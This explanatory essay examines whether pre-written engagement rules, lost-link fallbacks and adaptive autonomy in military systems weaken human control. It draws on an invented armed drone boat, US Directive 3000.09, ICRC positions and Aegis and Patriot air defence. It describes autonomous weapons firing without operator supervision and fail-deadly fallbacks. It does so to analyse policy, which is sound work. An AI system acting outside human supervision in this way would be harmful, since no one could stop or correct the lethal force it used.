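# Whether scripted rules, fallbacks and adaptive autonomy undermine human control of military systems

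## How military systems are programmed to act without an operator

Many military machines operate part of the time without anyone controlling them. A drone whose radio fails may fly itself home, and a homing missile steers itself over the last stretch to its target. In both cases, people wrote the behaviour beforehand as software rules, which the machine then carries out. Some rules concern navigation and are no more controversial than an autopilot. Others determine when a weapon fires, and governments, engineers and campaigners disagree about whether such rules weaken human control of force or are one way of exercising it.

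Militaries program systems to act without an operator in large part because of the weaknesses of the radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls dependence on the link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of them crash or drift off course when the signal is jammed or the operator is too far away. Remote control also ties up people. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera, takes a crew of three to six.

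### An invented patrol

In an imaginary example, an armed drone boat patrols outside an anchorage full of supply ships. Only an operator ashore picks targets for its machine gun. She watches the boat's cameras over a satellite link, which fails at 02:10.

For thirty seconds the boat keeps its course while its radio searches for a backup channel, because the engineers expected short dropouts and did not want the boat to stop for every one. Then one rule locks the gun and another puts the boat into a slow circle. At 02:14 a trawler cuts across the circle. A collision rule turns the boat away, and it resumes circling when the water is clear. At 02:20, ten minutes after the failure, the boat sets off along a stored route towards a rendezvous point to the south. Eleven minutes later its fuel drops below the reserve, and a fuel rule turns it towards the nearest harbour on a stored list. When the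 link comes back at 02:40, the boat is several miles from where it was when the link failed and is heading for a harbour that the operator did not choose.

Nobody gave the boat an order during that half hour. Engineers and a naval staff had decided its every move three months earlier, without knowing about the trawler.

### Engagement rules

An engagement rule is a condition, written in advance, under which a weapon system may classify, track or fire on something. The imaginary boat may track any craft within 2,000 metres. It may classify a craft as a possible attacker if the craft heads for the anchorage at more than 25 knots and sends no identification signal. It may fire only if the operator has selected that craft and the gun is unlocked.

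The term is easily confused with "rules of engagement", the orders that tell soldiers and sailors when they may use force. Those orders are written for people, who can interpret a phrase like "hostile intent". Software needs criteria that a sensor can measure, so the boat's program defines hostile intent as a combination of speed, heading and radio silence. Attackers may well fit that description, but so may a smuggler or a doctor in a hurry.

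### Scripted fallbacks

A scripted fallback is behaviour fixed in advance that starts when something fails. The usual example is an uncrewed vehicle returning to base after a lost link, meaning the loss of its radio or satellite connection to its operator. The table below, also invented, lists the boat's fallbacks. The collision rule is not strictly a fallback, since nothing has failed, but it must be ranked with them because it also controls the rudder.

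| Rank | Trigger | Condition | Action | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vessel on a collision course | Closer than 200 metres | Turn away and slow down | Nobody; it ends when the water is clear |
| 2 | Fuel below reserve | Boat at sea | Steer for the nearest listed harbour | Operator, over a working link |
| 3 | Link lost for 10 minutes | Boat at sea | Follow the stored route to the rendezvous point | Operator, over a working link |
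| 4 | Link lost for 30 seconds | Boat at sea | Circle slowly | Operator, over a working link |
| Unranked | Link lost for 30 seconds | Gun unlocked | Lock the gun | Operator, by hand, after the link returns |

The ranking matters when two triggers fire at once and their actions conflict. At 02:31 the boat had both a lost link and low fuel, and it could not steer for the rendezvous point and the harbour together, so it followed the higher row and headed for the harbour. If the engineers had ranked the two the other way round, the boat would have continued to the rendezvous point and perhaps run out of fuel on the way, with a loaded gun aboard and nobody near it. A commander might prefer even that if the enemy had just taken the harbour. The gun lock needs no rank because it conflicts with no other action. The engineers deliberately put it on a separate line because, if "circle and lock the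 gun" were a single action, a carelessly written program might release the lock when a higher row overrode the circling.

A strict ranking always produces a winner, even if nobody has checked that the winner is right. Ten independent triggers make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and no staff will think through each one. The timers need checking too. If the link comes back for two seconds every nine minutes and each brief return resets the clock, the ten-minute rule never fires, and the boat circles until its fuel runs low.

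The last column also overstates the operator's control. She may cancel the return to the rendezvous point "over a working link", but the return starts only when the link is not working, so she cannot use that authority until the connection comes back.

US policy requires a fallback for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a system to complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other conditions that match what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. When the link is lost, the system cannot get that input, so it must break off. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", but it adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. A US fallback therefore need not be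 the most cautious one possible.

### Adaptive autonomy and modification after approval

Adaptive autonomy is autonomy whose level the operator or the system can change during a mission. The imaginary boat might have three levels. At the lowest, the operator steers. At the middle level, she sets points on a chart and the boat finds its way between them. At the highest, the boat plans its own search of an area. The operator may raise the level because she has four other boats to watch, or the software may raise it because the video feed has become too poor for her to steer by.

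A scripted fallback starts only when something fails, whereas the level of autonomy can change during normal operation. Losing the communications link can trigger either one. One navy may program an armed uncrewed boat to return home with its gun locked when the link is lost, while another may program it to switch to its highest level of autonomy and continue the patrol. The second rule gives the boat more freedom when nobody can monitor it.

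Modification after approval covers any change to software, rules or learned parameters (the numbers a machine-learning program sets from data) once a system has passed its tests and reviews. If attackers switch to slower craft and the navy lowers the boat's threshold from 25 knots to 18, changing that one number brings much of the local fishing fleet within the engagement rule.

The Department of Defense describes larger changes in terms of operating states. A system's operating state is the condition or mode it is in, and it determines which of the system's rules apply. The boat can be patrolling, circling, returning, avoiding a collision or moored. A "state transition matrix" records which state can follow which. With five states there are twenty possible moves from one to another, and an update can allow a move that the designers had ruled out, such as from moored to returning. Such changes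 are subject to retesting rules. But the directive also treats the ability to make changes as a safety feature, and requires officials to verify before fielding that a system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### Deciding, foreseeing and stopping

Human control here means that responsible people can decide what force is used, foresee what the system will do, and stop it in time. They may have some of these abilities without the others. A pilot who launches a homing missile has decided on the target and can foresee the flight, but may be unable to call the missile back. The supervisor of a large drone swarm may have a working stop button but very little idea of what the swarm will do next.

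On the imaginary patrol, people decided whether to use force throughout, because the gun could not fire unless the operator chose a target, and it locked when she lost contact. Whether she could foresee the boat's movements depends on how well she knew the table, including the ranking. She could not stop anything the boat did for half an hour. How much that matters depends on what the boat could do in that time, and with its gun locked, the main risk was a collision.

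Official texts require different kinds of human control. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June on AI in national security, requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. That is close to the ability to stop a system, and it leaves open who made the decision to use force. Directive 3000.09 instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define.

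### The US definitions and the dispute over them

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons dates from January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called the new directive the first major update to the policy since then. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". This includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which need no further input to fire.

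A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended" to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of one model. The system may still, on its own, find and rank potential targets, decide when to fire and carry out terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself to the chosen target in the last part of an attack.

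An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this senior review, as are certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against equipment rather than people. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to the news site DefenseScoop (2023). The statement does not show whether the Pentagon was building no weapons that needed review or whether its weapons all fell within the exemptions.

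The imaginary boat is semi-autonomous. It would also have an autonomous mode, active only while the link is lost, if one line of the fallback table were changed so that after thirty seconds without a link the gun stayed unlocked and was allowed to fire on any fast, silent craft within 800 metres. The directive requires senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels would be hard to claim, because it covers only operator-supervised systems and the operator cannot supervise the boat while the link is lost.

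Real cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an online journal of law and policy, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific group of targets, but the directive does not specify whether the swarm may pursue the tanks individually once they are no longer a group.

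The word "intended" is also a problem, because nobody can tell from the hardware what was intended. The US company Anduril says its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. As Just Security puts it, such a weapon is semi-autonomous by choice, and a change of procedure alone could make it autonomous.

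In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande object that readers of the directive apply the definition to the drone or the munition, while software further back in the chain increasingly fuses the sensor feeds and assigns the targets. They would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage. The vocabulary is hard to use consistently, even in their own paper. They call Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" right after writing that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy at the level of a single platform.

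Even officers whose work depends on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy have misread it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that it required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong about the 2012 version, which was then in force. The 2023 version does not require this either.

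Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations defended the open wording about human judgment, arguing that the right level varies with the setting. The argument has some merit, since a gun that must hit a missile within seconds leaves no time for the deliberation that an attack on a building deserves. Just Security's article therefore recommends clearer examples and edge cases but would keep the basic scheme. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new directive had kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon system. It wants waivers from the senior review to be used sparingly, and it also wants a national law and an international treaty.

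The definitions may soon change. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon, which it calls the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the dangers of a rapid rewrite, asking what safeguards would apply if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No new version appears in news coverage up to the start of December, although an unpublished one may exist.

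### Four ways behaviour departs from intention

A weapon's category does not determine whether it will do what its commanders want. For that, the commanders' intention, the specification (the written statement of what the system should do) and the machine's behaviour must all match. The Department of Defense's glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so a weapon can follow its specification exactly and still produce one. The imaginary boat can go wrong in four ways. The examples assume the altered version, whose gun may fire without the operator, except where they concern only the boat's movements.

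The rule itself may be wrong. For example, a commander may want to stop attackers, and the staff may define an attacker as any fast craft that heads for the anchorage without sending an identification signal. If a motor launch speeds out to fetch a sick sailor from a supply ship, with its transponder switched off to save power, it fits that definition, and the armed boat following the rule fires on it. The programmers implemented the rule correctly, so the boat would have passed a test against the specification.

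In another case, the code does not carry out the rule. The specification now requires the gun to lock after thirty seconds without a message from the operator. But the programmer's code checks for any signal on the operator's frequency, so when a jammer fills that frequency with noise, the timer never starts and the gun stays unlocked. The staff specified the rule they intended, and a good test with a jammer would have found the fault in the code.

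A rule can also fail in surroundings its writers did not foresee. Suppose the rule about speed and silence worked well for a year because every civilian craft in the area sent an identification signal, as staff had checked. Then an earthquake cuts the power along the coast, and hundreds of people flee by sea in whatever boats they can find, many of them fast and almost none with a transponder. How often such surprises occur depends on the place. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where civilians move unpredictably and fighters hide among them. The title refers to an order he gave in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. He authorised fire at the wrong location,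 and two Rangers were wounded. Surroundings can mislead people on the spot too, but Ramos could at least weigh what he was hearing, whereas nobody can reconsider a fixed threshold of 25 knots once the link is down.

Finally, a sound rule may run at the wrong time. The boat is back at its pier, but nobody has changed its operating state from "patrolling" to "moored". Thirty seconds after a technician unplugs the antenna for cleaning, the engine starts and the boat pulls at its ropes, trying to circle. The code has correctly followed its rule for a lost link, which is sensible at sea.

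The four categories overlap. One could blame the pier accident on the specification, because it relied on a person to change the state by hand, or blame the earthquake case on staff who should have thought of refugees. It helps to ask what would have prevented the harm. Better wording would have spared the launch, and better testing would have caught the jammed timer. To protect the refugees, the navy would have needed a limit on where and when the rule applied, or a person able to suspend it. At the pier, a sensor on the mooring ropes would have prevented the accident. Sorting a real case this way requires both the written specification and the machine's logs, and militaries seldom publish either.

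## Three answers to the question

Suppose the altered patrol boat, whose gun may fire while the link is down, shoots at the motor launch that has come out for the sick sailor. Investigators could establish every fact about the rule, the code and the timing and still disagree about whether a human controlled the shot. On what may be called the delegation view, the naval staff controlled the shot three months earlier, and did so badly. On the displacement view, nobody controlled it, because no person considered that launch. Someone who takes the organisational view would first ask who had checked the rule, how many other boats carried it and how soon anyone could have prevented a second shot.

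All three views are about scripts, meaning any behaviour fixed in advance: engagement rules, fallbacks and the rules by which a system changes its own level of autonomy. Few writers hold any of these views in pure form.

### The delegation view

US defence officials and a number of military lawyers argue roughly as follows.

1. A weapon is a tool. People write its rules, test and approve them and decide when to switch it on, and those people remain responsible for what it does.
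2. The law of armed conflict sets standards for attacks, such as sparing civilians, and every weapon must meet them. It does not explicitly require a person to control the weapon at the moment of firing.
3. Commanders can judge beforehand where a rule will work and keep the weapon out of other places.
4. Machines do some tasks better than people, especially very fast ones and very tedious ones.
5. A script that people have tested and used in suitable surroundings therefore carries out their decision, and may do so more faithfully than a tired or overloaded operator.

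Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09 when the 2023 version came out, is a prominent defender of this position. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he called it a myth that US policy requires a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each engagement. The lawyer Michael Schmitt has long argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves.

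In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz points out that about forty militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. On the delegation view, those decades of use suggest that people can control weapons through scripts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, emphasises the limits on how the weapons were used. According to ICRC (2021), militaries mostly ran them in autonomous mode for short periods, against objects such as missiles and radars, where no civilians were present and a supervisor could step in. The record therefore supports using scripts under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether scripts can control an armed boat patrolling alone among fishing vessels.

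Critics accept that people, not machines, bear the responsibility. The ICRC insists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon. But critics deny that deciding to launch it amounts to deciding on each strike that follows.

The delegation view also depends on approval being a meaningful check. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early research and experiments. Much therefore depends on the senior review. CSIS explains that the 2012 version set a demanding standard, requiring senior officials to certify that a proposed weapon met eleven requirements on top of the usual legal and safety rules. But the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is also when staff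 have the least time to think a rule through.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, makes the legal argument in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, writing that little suggests the law demands human control as well if a weapon passes its legal review. The ICRC cites rules addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and concludes that people must judge the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out. These positions are closer than they look, because a law can require human judgement without specifying when it must take place. The dispute is then over whether judgement hours or months before the strike is enough.

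Air defence offers some support for the claim about performance. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. The system tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than people could and marks no-fire zones around them, while an operator confirms each target. Trabucco adds that a machine can watch an empty scene for hours without getting bored.

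Even opponents accept part of the case against relying on people. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, criticise the law scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons but credit him with describing soldiers realistically, including their flaws. They also think he is too optimistic about machines. Heller (2025) tries to answer that criticism in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

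The ICRC objects to comparing humans with machines. In its view, the real choice is whether people use weapons against targets they have chosen or targets they have not. Human error occurs either way, and people who have not chosen a target know less about it. This is the better comparison, since nobody proposes to remove people from war. But the ICRC's conclusion that autonomous weapons always make human errors worse does not follow. An operator who must choose each target when forty rockets arrive within a minute may choose badly or run out of time.

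### The displacement view

The ICRC states this view most fully. Human Rights Watch, the British campaign group Article 36 and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who has long opposed autonomous weapons, share most of it.

1. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, sensor readings that match a general "target profile" trigger its strikes. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place.
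2. The law requires human beings to judge whether each attack is lawful, and the answer depends on the circumstances.
3. Users of such a weapon must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.
4. Circumstances change after activation, and a profile cannot capture some of the ones that matter most, such as whether a fighter is surrendering.
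5. A supervisor may notice the change too late to stop the strike, or not at all.
6. A script therefore takes the decision away from the people who could have made it well, except where strict limits leave few possible strikes to judge.

The argument covers only the selection and attack of targets. The ICRC excludes autonomy in navigation and in locking on to a target that somebody has already defined. The argument therefore applies to the altered patrol boat but not to the original, which circles with its gun locked, so a critic could accept every row of the original boat's fallback table. The ICRC counts even mines as autonomous weapons, so a weapon can qualify without advanced software.

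Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC's 2026 paper puts the start at activation, much as one treaty applies several of its rules from the moment somebody lays a mine. Defenders of delegation may welcome this, because a judgement made at activation is then a judgement about the attack. The ICRC accepts such a judgement where limits are strict enough for the user to foresee the possible strikes, so the two camps then differ over how strict the limits must be.

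For the ICRC, the type of target matters a great deal. A warship is military by nature and will still be military when the weapon detects it, but a fast craft with no transponder may be civilian. The altered boat would therefore fail the ICRC's test almost anywhere civilians sail.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It wants other autonomous weapons to be subject to limits on targets, area, duration, scale and surroundings, with supervisors able to intervene in time. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the proposal as a significant development. In Defense One (2021), Scharre predicted that governments would end up debating what counts as "unpredictable". The clearest case is a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because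 neither the lawyers who reviewed it nor the commander who launched it can know what will trigger a strike. The boat's 25-knot threshold is entirely predictable as a rule, but nobody can predict who will cross it.

Supervision is also disputed, as US policy on air defence shows. The 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised defences against mass missile attacks from senior review, even when the supervisor is connected remotely over a network. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing such a weapon to fire even if the network fails and nobody is on site. That interpretation is debatable, because the exemption assumes there is a supervisor and waives only the review, without authorising the weapon to fire.

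Some of what a person contributes during an attack is hard to write into a rule. Scharre recounts a US air attack on a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The weapons officer of an F-15E was steering a guided weapon through its nose camera towards coordinates supplied by headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer diverted the weapon into a field. The tape later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

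Soldiers may also hold back when the law allows them to shoot. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre describes an encounter with a little girl and says that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her. The ICRC says this capacity for restraint is one of the things lost when humans no longer make the decision. But soldiers also shoot when they should not. Ramos, whose order sent fire to the wrong place, thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he would leave the decision with the platoon leader.

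The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Trabucco summarises the idea as having three elements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. A button press does not satisfy Article 36 if the person follows a computer's prompt without understanding it, so the group would also object to some weapons that have a human in the loop.

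Trabucco replies that the law already requires the information, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. She adds that requiring approval for each attack gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. That loss of speed may well be why some militaries will refuse the requirement, but it does not show that humans keep control without it.

Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgment" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act of stopping a weapon. The 2023 directive drops several references to "control", which a Pentagon official explained as a matter of technical accuracy. Human Rights Watch also noticed that the definition of an unintended engagement had changed from force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target, in the 2012 text, to force "against" them. On the group's reading, a strike that hits the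 right target but also damages a nearby waterworks may no longer count as a failure. The official said that the aim was to broaden the definition. Error rates recorded under the two versions may therefore not be comparable.

### The organisational view

Writers who take the organisational view draw on safety research and on studies of how armed forces work. Put together, their premises are these.

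1. Complex machines fail in ways that their designers did not foresee, whether or not a person approves each action.
2. The harm depends on the weapon's task, surroundings and ammunition, and on how soon somebody notices the failure and corrects it.
3. Many people share the decisions behind an attack, and whoever releases the weapon may decide very little.
4. Training, planning, maintenance and the reporting of mistakes affect all of this, and they vary between armed forces.
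5. A script therefore reveals little about human control until one knows the organisation that uses it.

Scharre's 2016 report develops the point about harm in the most detail, though he would reject part of the conclusion. To Scharre, controlling an autonomous system means foreseeing what it will do, including when it will fail, and correcting it in time. Risk then has two parts, the probability of losing control and the consequences, which depend on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before somebody corrects it.

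Suppose the altered boat can attack one craft every two minutes and carries ammunition for twelve attacks. If its rule is wrong, it may attack five craft if the operator regains contact after ten minutes, or twelve if she never does. Ten boats with the same faulty rule may attack 50 or 120. Ten human gunners would also make mistakes, but probably not the same one at the same moment. Scharre regards this variety in human error as a protection against mass failure.

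To isolate the effect of autonomy, he compares four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. He then imagines that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time available to search | Result of the software error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | Operator, before launch | About four and a half minutes of flight | One wrong object near the intended radar; the operator can hold fire afterwards |
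| Harpy loitering munition | The munition | More than two and a half hours | One wrong object anywhere in a wide area; others in flight may be impossible to recall |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Operator approves each radar | Long enough to search a wide area | One stray missile; the operator can refuse further targets |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many wrong targets as the drone has missiles |

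CSIS says the Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, which would widen the gap between it and the missile. Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon inherently has a higher damage potential than a semi-autonomous equivalent, so he only partly belongs to the organisational camp. Good organisation can make failures rarer and help people catch them sooner, but the script still affects how much harm a failure can do before people catch it.

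Scharre applies the same reasoning to weapons that lose their communications link. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and it may not use lethal force even to defend itself. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited force in self-defence, and a fail-deadly weapon may attack new targets that it finds. Scharre thinks a fail-dangerous fallback might be justified but is unsure that militaries need fully autonomous weapons for offensive missions. The altered patrol boat is hard to classify because its navy would probably call its shots self-defence, but a rule that treats every fast, silent craft as an attacker makes the boat fail-deadly in practice.

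Safety researchers disagree about how far good organisation can reduce the probability of failure. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling spreads their effects before anyone can react. According to the theory, accidents in such systems may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time.

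The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. Then a relief valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

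Theorists of high-reliability organisations study groups that run dangerous systems with few accidents. These groups train their people thoroughly, expect failures and learn from near misses. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that governs the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From the programme's start in 1963 until 2003, when an admiral testified to Congress about it, the navy lost one, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Submarines changed in other ways over those decades, so the programme may not explain the whole fall, but such a steep fall is hard to explain if organisation matters little.

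The two theories are compatible, because an accident rate can fall a long way without reaching zero. But even a low rate may be too high for a weapon in constant use. If a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one of every 10,000 encounters, a campaign with two million encounters would be expected to produce 200 such attacks. Militaries also face enemies who try to cause failures, which power station operators normally do not.

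Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy SUBSAFE, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents. Following Perrow's theory, his own remedy is to have a person approve each engagement, which loosens the coupling so that one mistake need not lead straight to the next. Operators failed to stop the Patriot air-defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but in Scharre's account they kept those errors from multiplying.

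Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, questions whether to look for control in the person who releases the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog that draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, she follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a rainy, overcast night. Before take-off, staff approve the target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

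Critics could say that this pilot merely presses a button when a computer suggests it. Ekelhof asks instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical targeting decisions, which she calls distributed control. She complains, both there and in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), that states endorse "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Distributed control is compatible with the earliest arguments for meaningful human control. As a paper for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, those arguments did not require physical control of the weapon.

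Ekelhof's example shows that control need not rest with the pilot. But the staff still chose that particular compound, so the example does not establish that control can exist when nobody chooses the target. With the altered boat, nobody from the programmer to the admiral chose the launch. A critic can therefore accept distributed control for the F-16 and still object to the boat.

Some recent advocacy mixes these views. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation, rather than autonomy itself. This argument emphasizes how militaries use the technology, but the group also asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions, which is closer to what the ICRC and Human Rights Watch want.

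### Where the views part

The strongest evidence against the delegation view would be cases in which competent staff wrote, tested and approved a rule and the weapon still attacked people the staff would have spared. The displacement view would be much weaker if scripts under loose limits were shown to cause fewer wrongful attacks than operators who choose each target. The organisational view would be hard to defend if the same failures occurred at similar rates in careful and careless armed forces.

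Incident counts cannot fully answer the question. Whether an earlier decision still qualifies as control depends partly on how control is defined, and whether there is a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, is partly a moral question.

| Point in dispute | Would favour the delegation view | Would favour the displacement view | Would favour the organisational view |
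|---|---|---|---|
| Whether engagement rules written in advance match what commanders intend | Weapons strike what commanders wanted, and better wording would have prevented most errors | Rules fail in situations that careful staff could not have foreseen | The same rule works in one force and fails in another |
| Whether fallbacks do what their authors intended | Vehicles reliably carry out the fallback, with the intended result | Vehicles carry out the fallback correctly and cause harm anyway | Most failures trace back to settings, maintenance or training |
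| Whether commanders can trust a fallback to take control | Engineers can show that the simple controller takes over in time | The proof rests on assumptions that combat breaks | The proof holds only where staff keep checking its assumptions |
| Whether a decision made before the link fails is still human control | Commanders can foresee the possible strikes well enough to judge them | Circumstances change too much even within tight limits | The answer depends on who set the limits and what they knew |
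| Whether operators keep track of autonomy that changes level | Operators know the current level and step in when needed | Operators lose track despite good training and displays | Training and displays explain most of the difference |
| Whether testing can keep up with modification after approval | Retests catch harmful changes before anyone uses the weapon | Behaviour changes in ways that tests miss | Forces that restrict and record changes catch the harmful ones, and others do not |
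| Who answers when the outcome departs from the rule | Investigators can identify the people who approved or activated the rule and hold them to account | Everyone involved acted reasonably, and nobody answers | Inquiries find the causes in the institution, which then changes its practice |

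## Do engagement rules written in advance match what commanders intend?

The best evidence comes from air defence, where militaries have let software launch missiles since the 1980s and governments have published unusually full accounts of several failures.

### From radar echo to launch

An air-defence crew has to find an object, work out what it is and decide whether to fire, sometimes in less than a minute. Radar echoes give a series of positions, called a track, from which the computer calculates the object's height, speed and direction. Software compares the track with stored descriptions of threats. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which the transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed gives no answer, just as an enemy missile would.

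Once the software has classified the track, a symbol appears on the operators' screens. Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile system, then works in one of two modes. In semi-automatic mode nothing launches until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement, so the Army needs something like the automatic mode. But he objects that this mode is nearly all or nothing, because operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

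### How Aegis crews write their rules

Aegis, the combat system on more than eighty US Navy warships, follows similar steps with more sensors and more kinds of weapon. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how Aegis computers merge readings from several sensors into one track and calculate where a missile could intercept the target. Crews govern these computers with if-then engagement rules called "doctrine statements", which the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* says "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions".

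A hypothetical rule might be to fire two missiles if a track is within 20 nautical miles, flies below 300 feet, approaches at more than 500 knots and gives no IFF reply. Each condition is someone's guess about how to distinguish an anti-ship missile from everything else in the air. The height condition rules out an airliner at cruising height, but a friendly jet that comes in low and fast with a dead transponder meets all four conditions.

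Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), explains that a crew working manually carries out every step. A "Semi-Auto" statement has the computer prepare part of the shot and an "Auto SM" statement has it prepare more, but a person must still act before a missile is launched. Under an "Auto-Special" statement, the computer fires at anything that meets the conditions unless somebody intervenes. A captain can combine these statements, for example by requiring a person's approval for shots at aircraft while using Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

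Officers and senior enlisted sailors draft the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Some are for a saturation attack, in which missiles arrive faster than the ten or twelve people on watch can handle. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he would test how those statements overlap, then group them so that one button activates them all. When the ship reaches its station, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons physically disabled and watches whether any local traffic would have triggered them.

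Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate a statement. According to Galluch, ships sail with no statements active unless the crew expects a fight. In a simulator, his sailors launched a missile manually in under a minute. With Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds, but only after an officer had turned a key that enabled the weapons. The crew then showed that they could destroy a missile in flight.

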